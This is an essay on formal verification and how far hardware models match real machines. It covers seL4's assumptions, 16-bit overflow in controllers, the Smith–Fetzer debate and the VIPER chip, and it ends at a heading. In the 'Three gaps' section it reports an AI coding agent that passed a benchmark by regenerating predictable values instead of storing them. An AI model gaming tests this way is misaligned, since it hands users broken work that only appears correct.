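# Formal Verification and the Hardware Beneath It

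## What a software proof says about a machine

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated specification. Testing checks a program on some inputs, while a proof covers every input. But a proof applies to mathematical objects, not physical computers, so verifiers write a mathematical description of the machine, called a hardware model, and prove that the program behaves correctly on it. Whether the program also behaves correctly on the physical computer depends on how accurately the model describes that computer.

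A specification is a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. For a sorting routine, it might require that the output be in ascending order and hold exactly the elements of the input. Without the second requirement, a routine that always returns an empty list would meet the specification.

Proofs about real programs run to many thousands of steps, too many for people to check by eye, so they use software called a proof assistant. People write the argument in a formal logic, and the assistant accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the rules. In a well-designed assistant, one small core, the proof kernel, must check every theorem before it is accepted, so a bug elsewhere in the tool cannot let a false theorem through. Isabelle/HOL is designed this way. It was used for the proofs of seL4, a small operating-system kernel that comes up throughout the field.

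The proof kernel is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that has to work as assumed for the proved property to hold in reality. Depending on the project, this may also include the compiler, the start-up code and the processor. "Trusted" means only that the result relies on these parts, not that anyone has checked them.

### From a line of code to a chip

Take one line of a program, `total = a + b`, and follow it down.

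1. Source code: the line as the programmer wrote it, in a language such as C.
2. Machine code: the instructions that a compiler makes out of the line. Fetch `a`, fetch `b`, add, store the result.
3. Instruction set architecture (ISA): the documented interface of the processor. It fixes what "add" computes, including what happens when the result does not fit. It normally leaves open how long the addition takes.
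4. Microarchitecture: the internal mechanisms that carry out the ISA, such as caches (small fast memories for recently used data), pipelines (which overlap the work of several instructions) and branch predictors (which guess where the program will go next). Two processors can share an ISA and have very different insides.
5. Register-transfer level (RTL): a description of the circuit, clock cycle by clock cycle, from which design tools derive the chip's layout.
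6. The physical chip, with its voltages, heat and manufacturing defects.

Software proofs usually stop at source code or machine code. The original seL4 proof, described in the article *seL4*, ran from an abstract specification down to 8,700 lines of C and assumed that the compiler, 600 lines of assembler, the boot code and the hardware were correct. The project later extended the proof to the binary, which is further than most projects go, and says users therefore no longer need to trust the compiler and linker. Such a proof still relies on assumptions about everything beneath the machine code. In seL4's case, it assumes that the hardware works as the formal model predicts.

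### The inference

Write P for the program, M for the hardware model and W for the real machine. An execution, or trace, is the sequence of states that a machine passes through in one run. Let S be the specification, taken as the set of all acceptable executions. The argument then has three lines:

- Software premise: Runs(P, M) ⊆ S. Every execution of P that the model allows is acceptable.
- Faithfulness premise: Runs(P, W) ⊆ Runs(P, M). The model allows everything the real machine does.
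- Conclusion: Runs(P, W) ⊆ S. Every execution of P on the real machine is acceptable.

The logic is trivial, since a subset of a subset is a subset. Verifying the software proves only the software premise. The faithfulness premise is a claim about a physical object, so support for it has to come from experiments, the manufacturer's documentation, or a separate proof about the circuit.

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for software in general. They write that a sound proof establishes that a program meets its requirements in every execution the model admits, provided the trusted computing base is itself correct. They call the difference between the model (M) and the real world (W) the model gap. W includes workloads, networks and users as well as hardware, which is the part that matters here.

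The faithfulness premise requires only that M allow everything W does. M may also allow behaviour that W never shows, and modellers often leave this slack on purpose because it makes the model simpler. Slack can cause false alarms, in which the verifier reports a failure that the real machine could never reach, but it cannot cause a false proof of a property of single executions. A false proof arises when the machine does something M rules out.

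### Two readings of 20,000

Suppose a controller adds two sensor readings and must shut an inlet valve whenever the sum exceeds 30,000. An engineer verifies it in a model where integers have no size limit. If both readings are 20,000, the sum is 40,000 and the valve shuts. The proof covers every pair of readings, and it would also hold with 32-bit integers, which can exceed two billion.

The device, however, stores integers as signed 16-bit values, which range from −32,768 to 32,767, so the sum does not fit. On a device that wraps around, the result is 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536. The controller compares this with 30,000 and leaves the valve open. The proof contains no mistake, and its software premise is true. The conclusion fails because the faithfulness premise is false.

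Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-Arduino*, study a real counterpart in programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that repeatedly read sensors, run their program and set their outputs. Open-source verifiers for these programs assume idealised integers, but many cheap controllers use 8-bit AVR chips, on which an ordinary C integer has 16 bits.

The main example is a tank alarm. An analogue-to-digital converter turns the tank's level into a number from 0 to 1,023. The program multiplies this number by 100 and scales the result to a percentage, and the alarm should sound at 80% or more. With 32-bit integers, the verifier, ESBMC, proves that it does. With 16-bit integers, ESBMC returns a counterexample in which the reading is 898 and the tank is about 88% full. The product, 89,800, wraps to 24,264, so the program computes a level of 23% and the alarm does not sound.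 Other readings fail too. No signed 16-bit number exceeds 32,767, so if the program scales by the converter's full range of 1,023, the computed level cannot exceed about 32% and the alarm will never sound, however full the tank is.

The repair is to give the verifier a short description of the board, which Dantas and colleagues write as H. It has four entries: the word width, the resolution of the analogue inputs, the resolution of the outputs, and a map from the program's input and output addresses to their roles and ranges. From the program and H the method builds a model of the device, and a theorem connects the two:

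Reach(device) ⊆ Reach(model built from P and H), if H correctly captures the device's word width and input ranges.

"Reach" is the set of states that the model or the device can get into. This is a conditional form of the faithfulness premise. The proof is short. The model reproduces 16-bit arithmetic exactly, replaces complicated floating-point blocks with any value in their declared range (which only adds behaviour), and excludes only inputs that the hardware never delivers, so it includes every behaviour of the device. The theorem leaves less to check, because an engineer can look up four entries. Dantas and colleagues took theirs from Arduino's official core libraries.

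However, their experiments treat every integer input as coming from a 10-bit converter, and they warn that a wrong range would make the result unsound. That range is wrong for the controller with two readings of 20,000. A 10-bit converter cannot produce 20,000, so the readings must arrive by some other route, perhaps over a network. With the tool's default range, the largest possible sum is 2,046, so the overflow check passes even though the valve stays open.

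On the evidence so far, genuine width defects are rare in practice. Dantas and colleagues ran the verifier on 123 third-party programs, and none contained one. The defects turned up only in test programs that the researchers wrote to exhibit them. Without input ranges, the verifier flagged 54 of the 123 programs for overflow, but all 54 were false alarms, typically caused by subtracting a small constant from an impossible reading such as −32,764. The paper calls the version without ranges "unsound in practice", although false alarms don't make a verifier unsound. Adding the ranges eliminated the false alarms but left the 54 programs unproven, along with 37 others that the tool could not decide. The remaining 32 had proofs. The third-party programs were mostly on-off logic and timers, so code that does a lot of analogue scaling might fare worse. Dantas and colleagues did not run any of this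 on physical boards.

### Secrets need two executions

The run with reading 898 is enough by itself to demonstrate the silent alarm. If both premises hold, the inference from model to machine is valid for any property whose violation a single execution can show, but confidentiality is not such a property.

Noninterference is the requirement that secrets make no difference to what an unprivileged user observes, and refuting it takes a pair of executions. *Hypercontracts* (2021) uses a system with a secret input, a public input and an output that an unprivileged user can see. Suppose one run has public input 0, secret 1 and output 1. That run alone cannot show whether the system leaks, since the output might always be 1. A second run with public input 0, secret 0 and output 0 reveals the leak, because only the secret changed and the output changed with it.

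*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops the general theory. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of a system's executions, whereas an ordinary property is a condition on each execution separately. The paper also shows how the subset argument can fail for hyperproperties. For example, suppose a model may output 0, 1, or a secret bit h, with nothing to settle which. Its set of possible outputs is {0, 1} whatever h is, so it satisfies the policy that possible outputs do not depend on secrets. A machine that always outputs h satisfies the faithfulness premise, because the model allows each of its runs, yet it reveals the secret every time.

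That example is contrived, but *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) gives one that uses a published algorithm. A program that shares a stack between concurrent threads does not leak its secret as long as each stack operation happens in one indivisible step. If that stack is replaced with a known concurrent stack whose every behaviour matches the indivisible one, the program can leak the secret, because whoever controls the scheduling of the threads can now influence the outcome.

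Some confidentiality policies still hold when executions are removed. Clarkson and Schneider identify these as the policies closed under subsets: if a set of executions satisfies the policy, so does every subset of it. Observational determinism is an example. It requires that any two executions that look alike to the unprivileged observer at the start continue to look alike, and removing executions does not affect the pairs that remain. The policy correctly rules out the model with the free choice between 0, 1 and h, but it also forbids all visible randomness, including harmless randomness from a scheduler.

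A careful verifier can therefore pick a policy that survives, but must also consider what the observer can see. A physical run consists of voltages and nanoseconds, while a model run consists of register and memory contents, so comparing them requires a translation. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, give the example of a screen that one description treats as characters and a lower-level one treats as pixels. They point out that a secrecy condition about characters will still be true when translated into pixels, but may be useless because the translated condition need not cover all the variables of the lower-level system.

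Time is the variable most often missing from the model of the machine. Suppose a program checks a PIN digit by digit and stops at the first wrong one. It has to reveal whether a guess is right, so a sensible policy is that it reveals nothing else. Any two runs in which the same guess is wrong must then look alike, even if the PINs differ. In a model without a clock, the program meets that policy because every wrong guess gets the same answer, "rejected". But a guess with three correct leading digits takes longer to reject than a guess with none, so an attacker who times the responses can find the PIN one digit at a time. The Spectre attacks exploit a similar gap in the model by observing traces left in a cache.

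### Omission and falsehood

The PIN checker and the valve controller both fail on hardware despite correct proofs, but for different reasons. The PIN checker's model has no clock, so it omits something real, though every statement in it may be true. The valve controller's model contains a statement about addition that is false on that device. Krentsel and colleagues include both kinds of failure when they define the model gap as conditions that M "omits or misrepresents".

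Omissions and falsehoods in a model also have different remedies. Testing whether the model's statements are accurate won't reveal a missing clock. Someone has to notice that time matters, add it to the model, and rewrite the specification to mention it. Someone can find a falsehood by comparing the model's predictions with the machine's behavior on the right inputs. Krentsel and colleagues mention a proof that data survives a crash, which assumes that a storage device writes everything out on command when it does not. The model is also false if an instruction returns a wrong result on a defective chip, or if a neural network proved safe in exact arithmetic runs on a processor that rounds and adds in a different order.

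The line between a model that omits something and one that is false is a little blurry. A model that doesn't represent memory faults omits something, but it also implies that memory always returns what the program stored, which is false when a bit flips. A workable test is to describe the machine's run in the model's vocabulary and check whether the model rules it out. If it does, the model contained a falsehood and the faithfulness premise has failed. If the model allows the run and the harm happened anyway, the vocabulary was missing something.

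Both kinds of gap can sometimes close completely. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder required only to output (x + y) mod 256. A model can represent all 65,536 input pairs, and they hold that one can certify the gap closed for that one property. Timing, power consumption, temperature tolerance and faults would each require extending the model, and each extension could have its own gap. Even for the output property, the gap is closed only "under fixed Boolean semantics", which assumes that the adder's wires carry clean zeros and ones.

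## The argument that proof cannot reach the physical machine, and the replies

Nobody can prove the faithfulness premise mathematically, because it is about a physical object. In the 1980s, critics argued from this that program verification was misnamed, or even impossible. Verification researchers replied, some of them furiously, and most current positions on the model gap go back to that exchange.

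### Smith and the moonrise

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat didn't believe the report, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York, and no counter-attack followed. The radar had detected the rising moon, which the system's designers had not considered.

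Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asks whether a correctness proof would have prevented the false alarm. Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked at Xerox and Stanford, wrote the paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, and his answer is no. His argument has five steps:

1. Programmers write a program in terms of a model of its subject. A program that doses drugs might treat the rate at which a patient absorbs the drug as proportional to body weight.
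2. Every model leaves things out, and has to, because a model that left out nothing would be too complicated to use.
3. The computer acts on the world itself, including everything the model left out. The drug goes into a real patient.
4. People write the specification in terms of the same model as the program.
5. A correctness proof shows that any system that obeys the program satisfies the specification. It compares two descriptions that share a model, and never compares the model with the world.

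So a proof cannot establish that the system will do what its builders want. Smith thinks computer scientists should replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". He adds that simulation has the same limitation, since programmers build simulations from models too. He puts more trust in a record of use in the program's real setting, but no one could collect such a record for the missile-defence software then under discussion.

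His paper contains two different kinds of failure. In one, a program must factor a number C, and its specification requires it to produce A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. This meets the specification, and a proof of that would be valid, but nobody wanted that answer. If the programmer rules out 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Here the specification is at fault. In the other, at Thule, the model of the sky omitted the moon, so the alarm would have sounded even if the specification had been flawless ("report missiles only when there are missiles").

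Smith worried little about hardware, which he calls the easiest level to get right, though he mentions a faulty chip in another American warning system that put random digits into the count of incoming missiles. Parts of the paper are now out of date. He put the state of the art at programs of several hundred lines, and the seL4 proof covers 8,700 lines of C. But none of the five steps depends on program size.

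The argument is weakest where it moves from "every model leaves things out" to a conclusion about any particular proof. An omission matters only if it lets the machine do something the model rules out, or hides something the specification should have mentioned. A processor model that ignores the colour of the casing is incomplete, but that omission does no harm. Smith more or less grants this when he says that all models fail to match the world in indefinitely many ways, and that the one at Thule failed in a way that mattered. People have to examine a given machine to find out which omissions matter for it.

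### Fetzer's stronger claim

Three years later the philosopher James Fetzer took the argument further in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large professional society for computing. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, claims that the term "program verification" runs together two kinds of thing. An algorithm is an abstract procedure. A program, once it is running on a computer, makes physical things happen. From there the argument is short:

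1. Deductive proof can give certainty about abstract objects such as algorithms.
2. A computer running a program is a causal system, and people learn how causal systems behave only from experience, which never gives certainty.
3. Therefore no deductive proof can guarantee how a running program will perform.

As a completely reliable way to guarantee performance, he concludes, program verification is "not even a theoretical possibility".

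Fetzer's objection differs from the one DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis made in 1979. They argued that proofs about programs are so long and boring that nobody reads them, so they never get the scrutiny that weeds out bad proofs in mathematics. This casts doubt on the software premise, and proof assistants with a small kernel have largely answered it. Fetzer doubted the faithfulness premise, and better proof checking doesn't address that doubt.

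Fetzer's main target was Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 column in which the logician Jon Barwise explained the dispute to mathematicians, quotes the passage at issue. In it, Hoare wrote in 1969 that programming is an exact science because all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be worked out from its text by pure deduction. A reader, Richard Dudley, pointed out that Barwise had dropped a phrase, since Hoare had written of the consequences of executing the program "in any given environment". Dudley also noted that when Hoare declared computers to be mathematical machines in a later article, he went on to say that all the actual evidence was against this. Barwise replied that the missing phrase does not settle the dispute, because "environment" might mean a physical computer or a mathematical description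 of one. Fetzer is right that proof is impossible if it means a physical computer, but if it means a mathematical description, proof is possible and is as useful as the description is accurate.

### The replies

In *Editorial Process Verification*, a joint letter to the magazine, ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said Fetzer had attacked a position no verification researcher held, that proof gives an absolute guarantee about execution on hardware. They wrote that he had cited no paper that claimed this and had ignored many that carefully set out the limits of proof. They also argued that his reasoning would condemn every other method of analysing a program without running it.

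Fetzer's answer, printed below the letter, was at least as rude. He insisted that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, another pioneer of the field, had held the view he attacked. He conceded that one of his sentences, about programs in assembly language, might be "literally false". More usefully, he restated his thesis that verification cannot guarantee the performance of any program and that nobody should pursue it in the belief that it can. He said he had never called verification useless. The better replies don't dispute his thesis, which is hard to disagree with.

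Barwise reports two replies to Fetzer. Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) regard verification as a science that tries to make highly accurate predictions about programs running on computers, and they reject the assumption that it aims at certainty. A physical AND gate does not always behave like the Boolean function that describes it, but they consider the difference small enough to make Fetzer's objection unimportant. Denying any relation between the gate and the function, they say, would mean denying that mathematics can usefully model anything, including in physics. Dobson and Randell, whom the editor had asked to put the affair in perspective, blame both sides. In their view, proponents of verification had oversold it, and Fetzer had confused the reasons why a program works with the reasons for believing that it works. They take a proof to be a reason for believing that a program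 works, one that rules out certain kinds of error.

Barwise thinks the defenders gave up too much when they retreated from mathematics to science. He regards verification as applied mathematics. An engineer proves a theorem about a model, and the theorem applies to the world as far as the model fits it. Evidence for the fit comes from experience or, for something people built, from knowing how they built it. He sees no special problem with computers, and says that models of them and their programs are better than average. The mistake to avoid, which he calls the Fallacy of Identification, is forgetting that the model and the thing are different objects. He worries much more about modelling the computer's surroundings. Proving a whole air traffic control system correct would require modelling its users and every unexpected situation they might get into, and he thinks modelling the computer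 is easy by comparison.

*Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), posted to a mailing list about system safety decades after Fetzer's argument, replies that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and that a specification can be trivially true. Every program meets such a specification, including programs running on real hardware, and the proof takes a single step. This refutes the flat claim that program verification is impossible. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether a valve will shut, because a specification that no behaviour could violate places no constraint on what the machine does. Fetzer's argument still holds for every useful specification.

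By then few people still disputed the logical point. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist who had been one of the ten signatories, made almost exactly the argument Smith had made in 1985 in a later column for the same magazine. The blogger egdaylight quotes her as writing that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other.

In 1989 both sides cited Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge. The ten signatories recommended a technical report of hers as a current reference. Fetzer cited her forthcoming paper, *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (Cohn, 1989), as evidence that someone in the field understood the problem, though he noted with surprise that she had rejected his own analysis elsewhere in the same issue. Her subject was a chip that companies were already selling as verified.

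### VIPER

Engineers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed the VIPER microprocessor for uses such as civil aviation and the control of nuclear power plants. They meant it for formal verification from the start and kept it simple. It had a minimal set of instructions, it did not allow interrupts in the usual sense (signals that make a processor drop what it is doing and attend to something else), and it stopped if it detected that it was in an error state. They described it at several levels, each more concrete than the one above, and subcontracted part of the proof to Cambridge. By the time she wrote, Cohn could report the following:

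| Description of VIPER | What it covers | State of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification | The effect of each instruction on memory and the visible registers | The standard for the levels below |
| Major-state model | Each instruction as a sequence of events, with some internal registers | Cohn proved that it agrees with the top level |
| Block model | The instruction decoder, arithmetic unit and memory, and the connections between them | Cohn derived what each instruction does, but did not complete the proof that this agrees with the top level |
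| Gate-level design | The logic gates | One of the designers checked it with a simulation method; no formal proof |

The finished part of the proof is weaker than it sounds. The top-level specification and the major-state model use the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof never has to work out what that expression computes. It establishes that events happen in the right order, but does not establish that VIPER adds correctly. The block model does deal with arithmetic, and its derivations ran to several million elementary steps, but the comparison with the top level was left undone "for practical reasons".

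The derivations also assumed that nobody reset the machine in the middle of an instruction and that its time-out never triggered. The top-level specification doesn't mention resets or time-outs, so even a complete proof against it would not have shown that VIPER resets properly.

Charter Technologies, which offered development tools for VIPER, claimed in a brochure that VIPER was the first microprocessor on the market with both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". Cohn found the same claim on the registration form for a VIPER symposium at the laboratory. Cambridge Consultants wrote that the gate-level design had been "proven to conform" to the specification of the instruction set. Cohn says Charter's wording may just be imprecise, since one can't prove anything about a physical chip. She says the Cambridge Consultants statement "could be called a false claim",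 because to her knowledge nobody had a formal proof at or near the gate level.

In her own experience with the models, the proof work turned up fairly minor errors in the top-level specification and the major-state model, none of which appeared in the manufactured chips. The manufacturers were already building the chips when the Cambridge work on the major-state model began, and they seem to have worked from different design documents. By the same reasoning, a chip could contain mistakes that do not appear in the model.

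The laboratory supplied the block model partly as a diagram, and Cohn had to translate it into logic herself, guessing some of the connections from the names of the lines. In her first attempt she swapped two line names. She then deduced many plausible-looking results from the faulty description and discovered the error late, through an inspection she calls unsystematic. The proof assistant could not have detected the error, because every step followed from the description she had given it. The designers found a separate typographical error when they read some of her results and thought them odd. The best check on this kind of mistake may be for people who know the design well to read the formal description.

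Cohn concludes that anyone who calls a device verified should say which behaviours the proof covers, down to which level of detail, and under which assumptions. She also suggests, explicitly as a guess, that a design verified only at a fairly abstract level does not yet seem significantly safer than any other design. She sees this as a reason for more research.

In 1991 Charter Technologies sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging that the ministry had misrepresented the proof. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no judge ruled on what a seller may call "proved".

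Very little of the trouble with VIPER concerned the uncertainty of physical knowledge. An unfinished proof is different from an impossible one. Fetzer's argument, taken alone, makes it rather easy for a manufacturer to evade questions about a missing gate-level proof by answering that no one can prove anything about a chip.

### Three gaps

A vocabulary that keeps these failures apart is useful, and Krentsel and colleagues, who cite Smith as a forerunner, supply one. To the program P, the hardware model M and the real world W they add the intent I, which is what the responsible people actually want; the requirements R, which are what someone wrote down; and an evaluator E, which may be a test suite or a proof checker. (R plays the part that the specification S played in the inference from model to machine.) They then distinguish:

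- the requirement gap, between I and R;
- the model gap, between M and W;
- the evaluation gap, which exists when E accepts P although P violates R in some execution that M allows.

For a fixed R and M, a sound proof closes the evaluation gap completely if the proof checker is also sound. Krentsel and colleagues hold that people cannot, in general, certify that either of the other two gaps is closed in an open and changing world.

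Each of the earlier cases fits one of these terms. The factoring program that returns 1 and 14 has a requirement gap, as does VIPER's specification, which does not cover resets. The moon at Thule and Cohn's interchanged lines are examples of the model gap. The missing proofs at the block and gate levels left an evaluation gap, which more work could have closed.

Krentsel and colleagues doubt that writing better requirements can close the requirement gap, because people recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can state the rule it breaks. In their example, an AI coding agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps values and returns them on request. The agent made it six times faster, and the result passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program regenerated them when asked. Nobody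 had thought to specify that the program must store the values it was given. The benchmark was also a poor model of real use, where values are arbitrary, so the program exploited both a requirement gap and a model gap.

They add that a model can become outdated. A program for a graphics processor can pass every check and run well, then fail when a driver update leaves it with less memory. A processor's behaviour can likewise change after the proof is finished. Still, their claim about certification rests on argument rather than measurement, and it concerns open, changing systems. The instruction set of a particular chip is much less open than the habits of a database's users. Barwise held roughly this view in 1989.

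### The same dispute about AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems in high-stakes uses should come with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Tegmark and Omohundro made a related proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), with examples such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

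Smith's argument applies here unchanged. The guarantee is relative to the world model, so the difficulty of predicting the world becomes the difficulty of building the model. How difficult that is depends largely on the property to be proved. Proving that nothing a DNA synthesiser makes will ever hurt anyone would require a model of viruses, human bodies and customer behaviour, and nothing close to that exists. Proving that the machine refuses every sequence on a fixed list requires only a model of the machine. The list may be incomplete, but that is a requirement gap, which biologists can work on without simulating a human body. Critics of provable safety often assume the more ambitious property, and advocates sometimes invite this by talking as though a proof about the machine settled what happens outside it.

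Advocates can reply that the physics is known. The physicist Sean Carroll has argued that the Standard Model of particle physics together with general relativity accounts for everything in ordinary human experience. If so, a world model can be based on exact laws. But no one calculates the behaviour of a processor from quantum field theory. Engineers use separate approximations for semiconductors, fluids and optical fibres, and tune each to measurements. There is no general method for deriving these approximations from the underlying laws with a guaranteed bound on the error.

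The approximations are not arbitrary. Physicists usually know what they have left out and why it is safe to do so, as with the effect of gravity between water molecules on the freezing point, and they can often check with a finer calculation. This gives well-founded confidence, which is what Barwise said applied mathematics gives, but it isn't a proof. The debate may also be irrelevant to hardware. The valve controller failed because its integers had 16 bits, and the PIN checker failed because its model had no clock. Neither failure involved a gap in fundamental physics, and anyone who looked could have found the relevant facts.

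A better defence is that engineers can choose what they build. They need to verify only the programs they use, and they can write those in a form that makes proof feasible. The theorem that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually halt is sometimes cited against verification, but it does not prevent this. Engineers can design machines the same way, as the designers of VIPER did. Proposals for provably compliant hardware, meaning chips built to enforce stated rules on their own use, extend the idea. This defence depends on changing W to suit M, whereas the appeal to physics depends on improving M until it matches W. It works only for the parts of the world that people design. Proving that a program never writes outside its own memory requires a model of one computer, but proving that it never sets off an unknown bug in somebody else's server requires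 a model of every server it might contact, none of which the programmer designed.

AI systems that write proofs would help in a narrower way. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could accept a design from an AI system they don't trust if it came with a proof that passed a trusted checker. That would make the evaluation gap easier to close. It would leave the other two gaps unchanged, as Krentsel and colleagues say of proofs in general.

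### How large is the gap?

Everyone in this dispute can accept that certainty about a physical device is unavailable. What follows for someone who has a proof and a machine is less obvious, and a little set theory helps. Suppose the software premise holds, so that every execution the model allows is acceptable. Then an unacceptable execution must be one that the model does not allow, and therefore, for the machine in use:

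Pr(unacceptable execution) ≤ Pr(execution that the model rules out)

If a program is proved correct for a model of the machine, and one run in ten million departs from that model, then at most one run in ten million breaks the specification. Without the proof there is no such limit, because the program might fail often even on a machine that behaves exactly as the model predicts. Smith and Fetzer give a good reason to think that nobody can prove the rate of departures to be zero. But an engineer deciding whether to install the device needs to know how high the rate is, and their reasoning would be the same for one in ten as for one in a trillion.

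The bound applies only to harms that the specification covers and that a single execution can reveal, so it excludes leaks through timing. It also assumes that the machine departs from its model at a stable rate, which is reasonable for a worn component but wrong for an attacker. An attacker who has found one input that causes a departure can supply it every time, however rarely it would occur by accident.

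Engineers can also reduce the right-hand side. They can loosen the model so that it allows more of what the machine really does, but this makes the program harder to prove correct because the proof must cover the extra behaviour. Alternatively, they can build a machine that does fewer surprising things, which means giving up some features or speed. VIPER's designers did this when they left out ordinary interrupts.

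## What verified systems assume about their hardware

A system proved correct can fail only in executions that the hardware model rules out, so anyone who relies on the proof needs to know what the model assumes. The seL4 project publishes a list of seven such assumptions, written for readers with no background in formal verification.

### The seL4 list

seL4 keeps the programs that run on top of it apart from one another and from the kernel itself. When one of the assumptions fails, the usual danger is that a program can read or change memory that isn't its own.

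C cannot express some of what a kernel does, such as saving a program's registers (the processor's small working stores) when that program calls the kernel. seL4 handles these tasks in about 340 lines of Arm assembly code, which the proof assumes are correct. If one of those lines restored the wrong register, a program could resume with another program's value, even though everything proved about the C code would still be true.

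The proof also assumes that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its operating conditions, such as its temperature range. The project's example of a failure is a cosmic ray that changes memory. If the ray flipped one bit in a table that records which program may use which memory, a program could gain access that the kernel never granted.

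seL4's model leaves out the management of caches and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store of recent address translations. The proof assumes that the low-level code manages both correctly and that they then have no effect on what the kernel does. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor's memory management unit (MMU) translates into physical addresses using tables that the kernel maintains. Because looking up the tables is slow, the processor reuses translations stored in the TLB, and the kernel has to clear out old entries when it changes the tables. If the kernel takes a page of memory from program A and gives it to program B but an old entry survives, A can still read and write B's page even though the tables forbid it.

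About 1,200 lines of boot code bring the kernel into a consistent initial state, and the proof covers only what happens after that. If the boot code mistakenly gave two programs overlapping memory, the proof would not apply to anything that followed. The project proved an earlier version of this code correct, but only down to an executable specification.

Virtual memory is on the list even though the team has fully verified how the kernel uses address translation to protect itself and to separate programs. The kernel's own reads and writes also go through translation, and the model assumes that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs. To justify this assumption, the team worked out conditions that the kernel must meet and proved that it meets them. The proof assistant checked those proofs but could not check that the set of conditions was complete. On that point, the project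 says, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". If the team missed one, the kernel might change a translation it was relying on and then write to the wrong place.

Some devices, such as network cards, use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory without going through the processor. The memory management unit does not check these accesses, so seL4's proof assumes that such devices are absent or behave correctly. If a faulty driver gave a network card the wrong address, the card could write incoming packets over the kernel, even if the kernel's own code were correct. The project therefore says that the proof holds only if the drivers of these devices are also formally verified.

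The seventh assumption, used only by the confidentiality proof, is that the hardware model captures every channel through which information can flow. The project writes, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers all the storage inside the kernel through which a secret might pass, but no timing channels, so a program might still learn about another's secrets by measuring how long its own memory accesses take. Time protection, a set of kernel mechanisms that need help from the hardware, aims to close such channels. The confidentiality proof remains valid, but its conclusion holds only for channels in the model. When the verification company Proofcraft finished the proof for 64-bit Arm, the seL4 announcement made the result explicitly conditional on this list of assumptions.

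### Why publish a list of weak points?

The seL4 team argues that the assumptions are not limitations, because anyone who wants to trust the kernel now has to examine only a small number of specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. This is clearly right for the assembly and boot code, since a careful reader can get through about 1,500 lines. It is less convincing for "the hardware works as the formal model predicts", because that single assumption covers an entire processor.

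A published list of assumptions also lets outsiders see what has changed. *The Proof*, an archived page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed the kernel, counted about 600 lines of assembly. It also described work under way to remove the DMA assumption on Arm with a System MMU, which checks the addresses that devices use. The assembly count has since fallen, but the DMA assumption remains.

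There is some evidence that the listed assumptions are the right places to look for defects. The seL4 project completed its functional correctness proof in 2009 and reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and deployment since then. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code in the verified configurations, including the hardware and compiler assumptions and the boot code. It also found defects in configurations without a proof, such as the multicore version. The team runs hundreds of tests on every code change, with especially dense coverage of assumed interfaces such as caching.

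This is the project's own count, and it does not show how many defects came from hardware assumptions. A flaw that only a determined attacker would trigger might also be missing from the record, because ordinary use is unlikely to expose it.

### Where the models come from

For a long time, a proof team that needed a formal model of a processor had to write one from the manufacturer's manual. Fox and Myreen (2010) did this for Arm in *A Trustworthy Monadic Formalization of the ARMv7 Instruction Set Architecture* and checked the model by comparing its results with those of instructions run on Arm development boards. The binary proof of seL4 for 32-bit Arm builds on the same line of work.

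Arm later produced its own model. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project at the company to generate an executable specification from the same material as its manuals. Arm tested the specification with the suite its engineers use to check new processor designs, and published a machine-readable version in 2017.

Armstrong, Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS*, automatically translated Arm's internal definitions into Sail, a language for describing instruction set architectures (ISAs). They also wrote Sail models of RISC-V, an open ISA, and CHERI-MIPS, a research design that adds hardware checks on memory access. From a single Sail description, tools generate both an emulator, which runs programs, and definitions for proof assistants, so the team can test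 the same model that others use in proofs. The emulators were complete enough to boot operating systems, including seL4.

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, call a specification "executable as a test oracle" if a computer can use it to determine whether an observed behaviour is allowed. Such an ISA model lets engineers test the faithfulness premise one run at a time. A single run on the chip that the model forbids refutes the premise, though someone then has to decide whether the chip or the model is wrong. Passing tests prove much less, because they can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible cases. A 64-bit addition instruction alone has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible input pairs, even with the rest of the machine's state fixed.

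The 2019 Sail models describe only sequential behaviour, meaning one stream of instructions at a time. When several cores share memory, one core's writes can become visible to the others in surprising orders, and describing this takes a separate concurrency model. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod say that researchers have joined instruction-set and concurrency models for some architectures, but that combining these with models of programming languages is still an active research topic. Instruction-set models, like the ISA itself, normally leave out timing. They also cover only the processor core, so they can't help with the DMA assumption.

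### Errors in the manual

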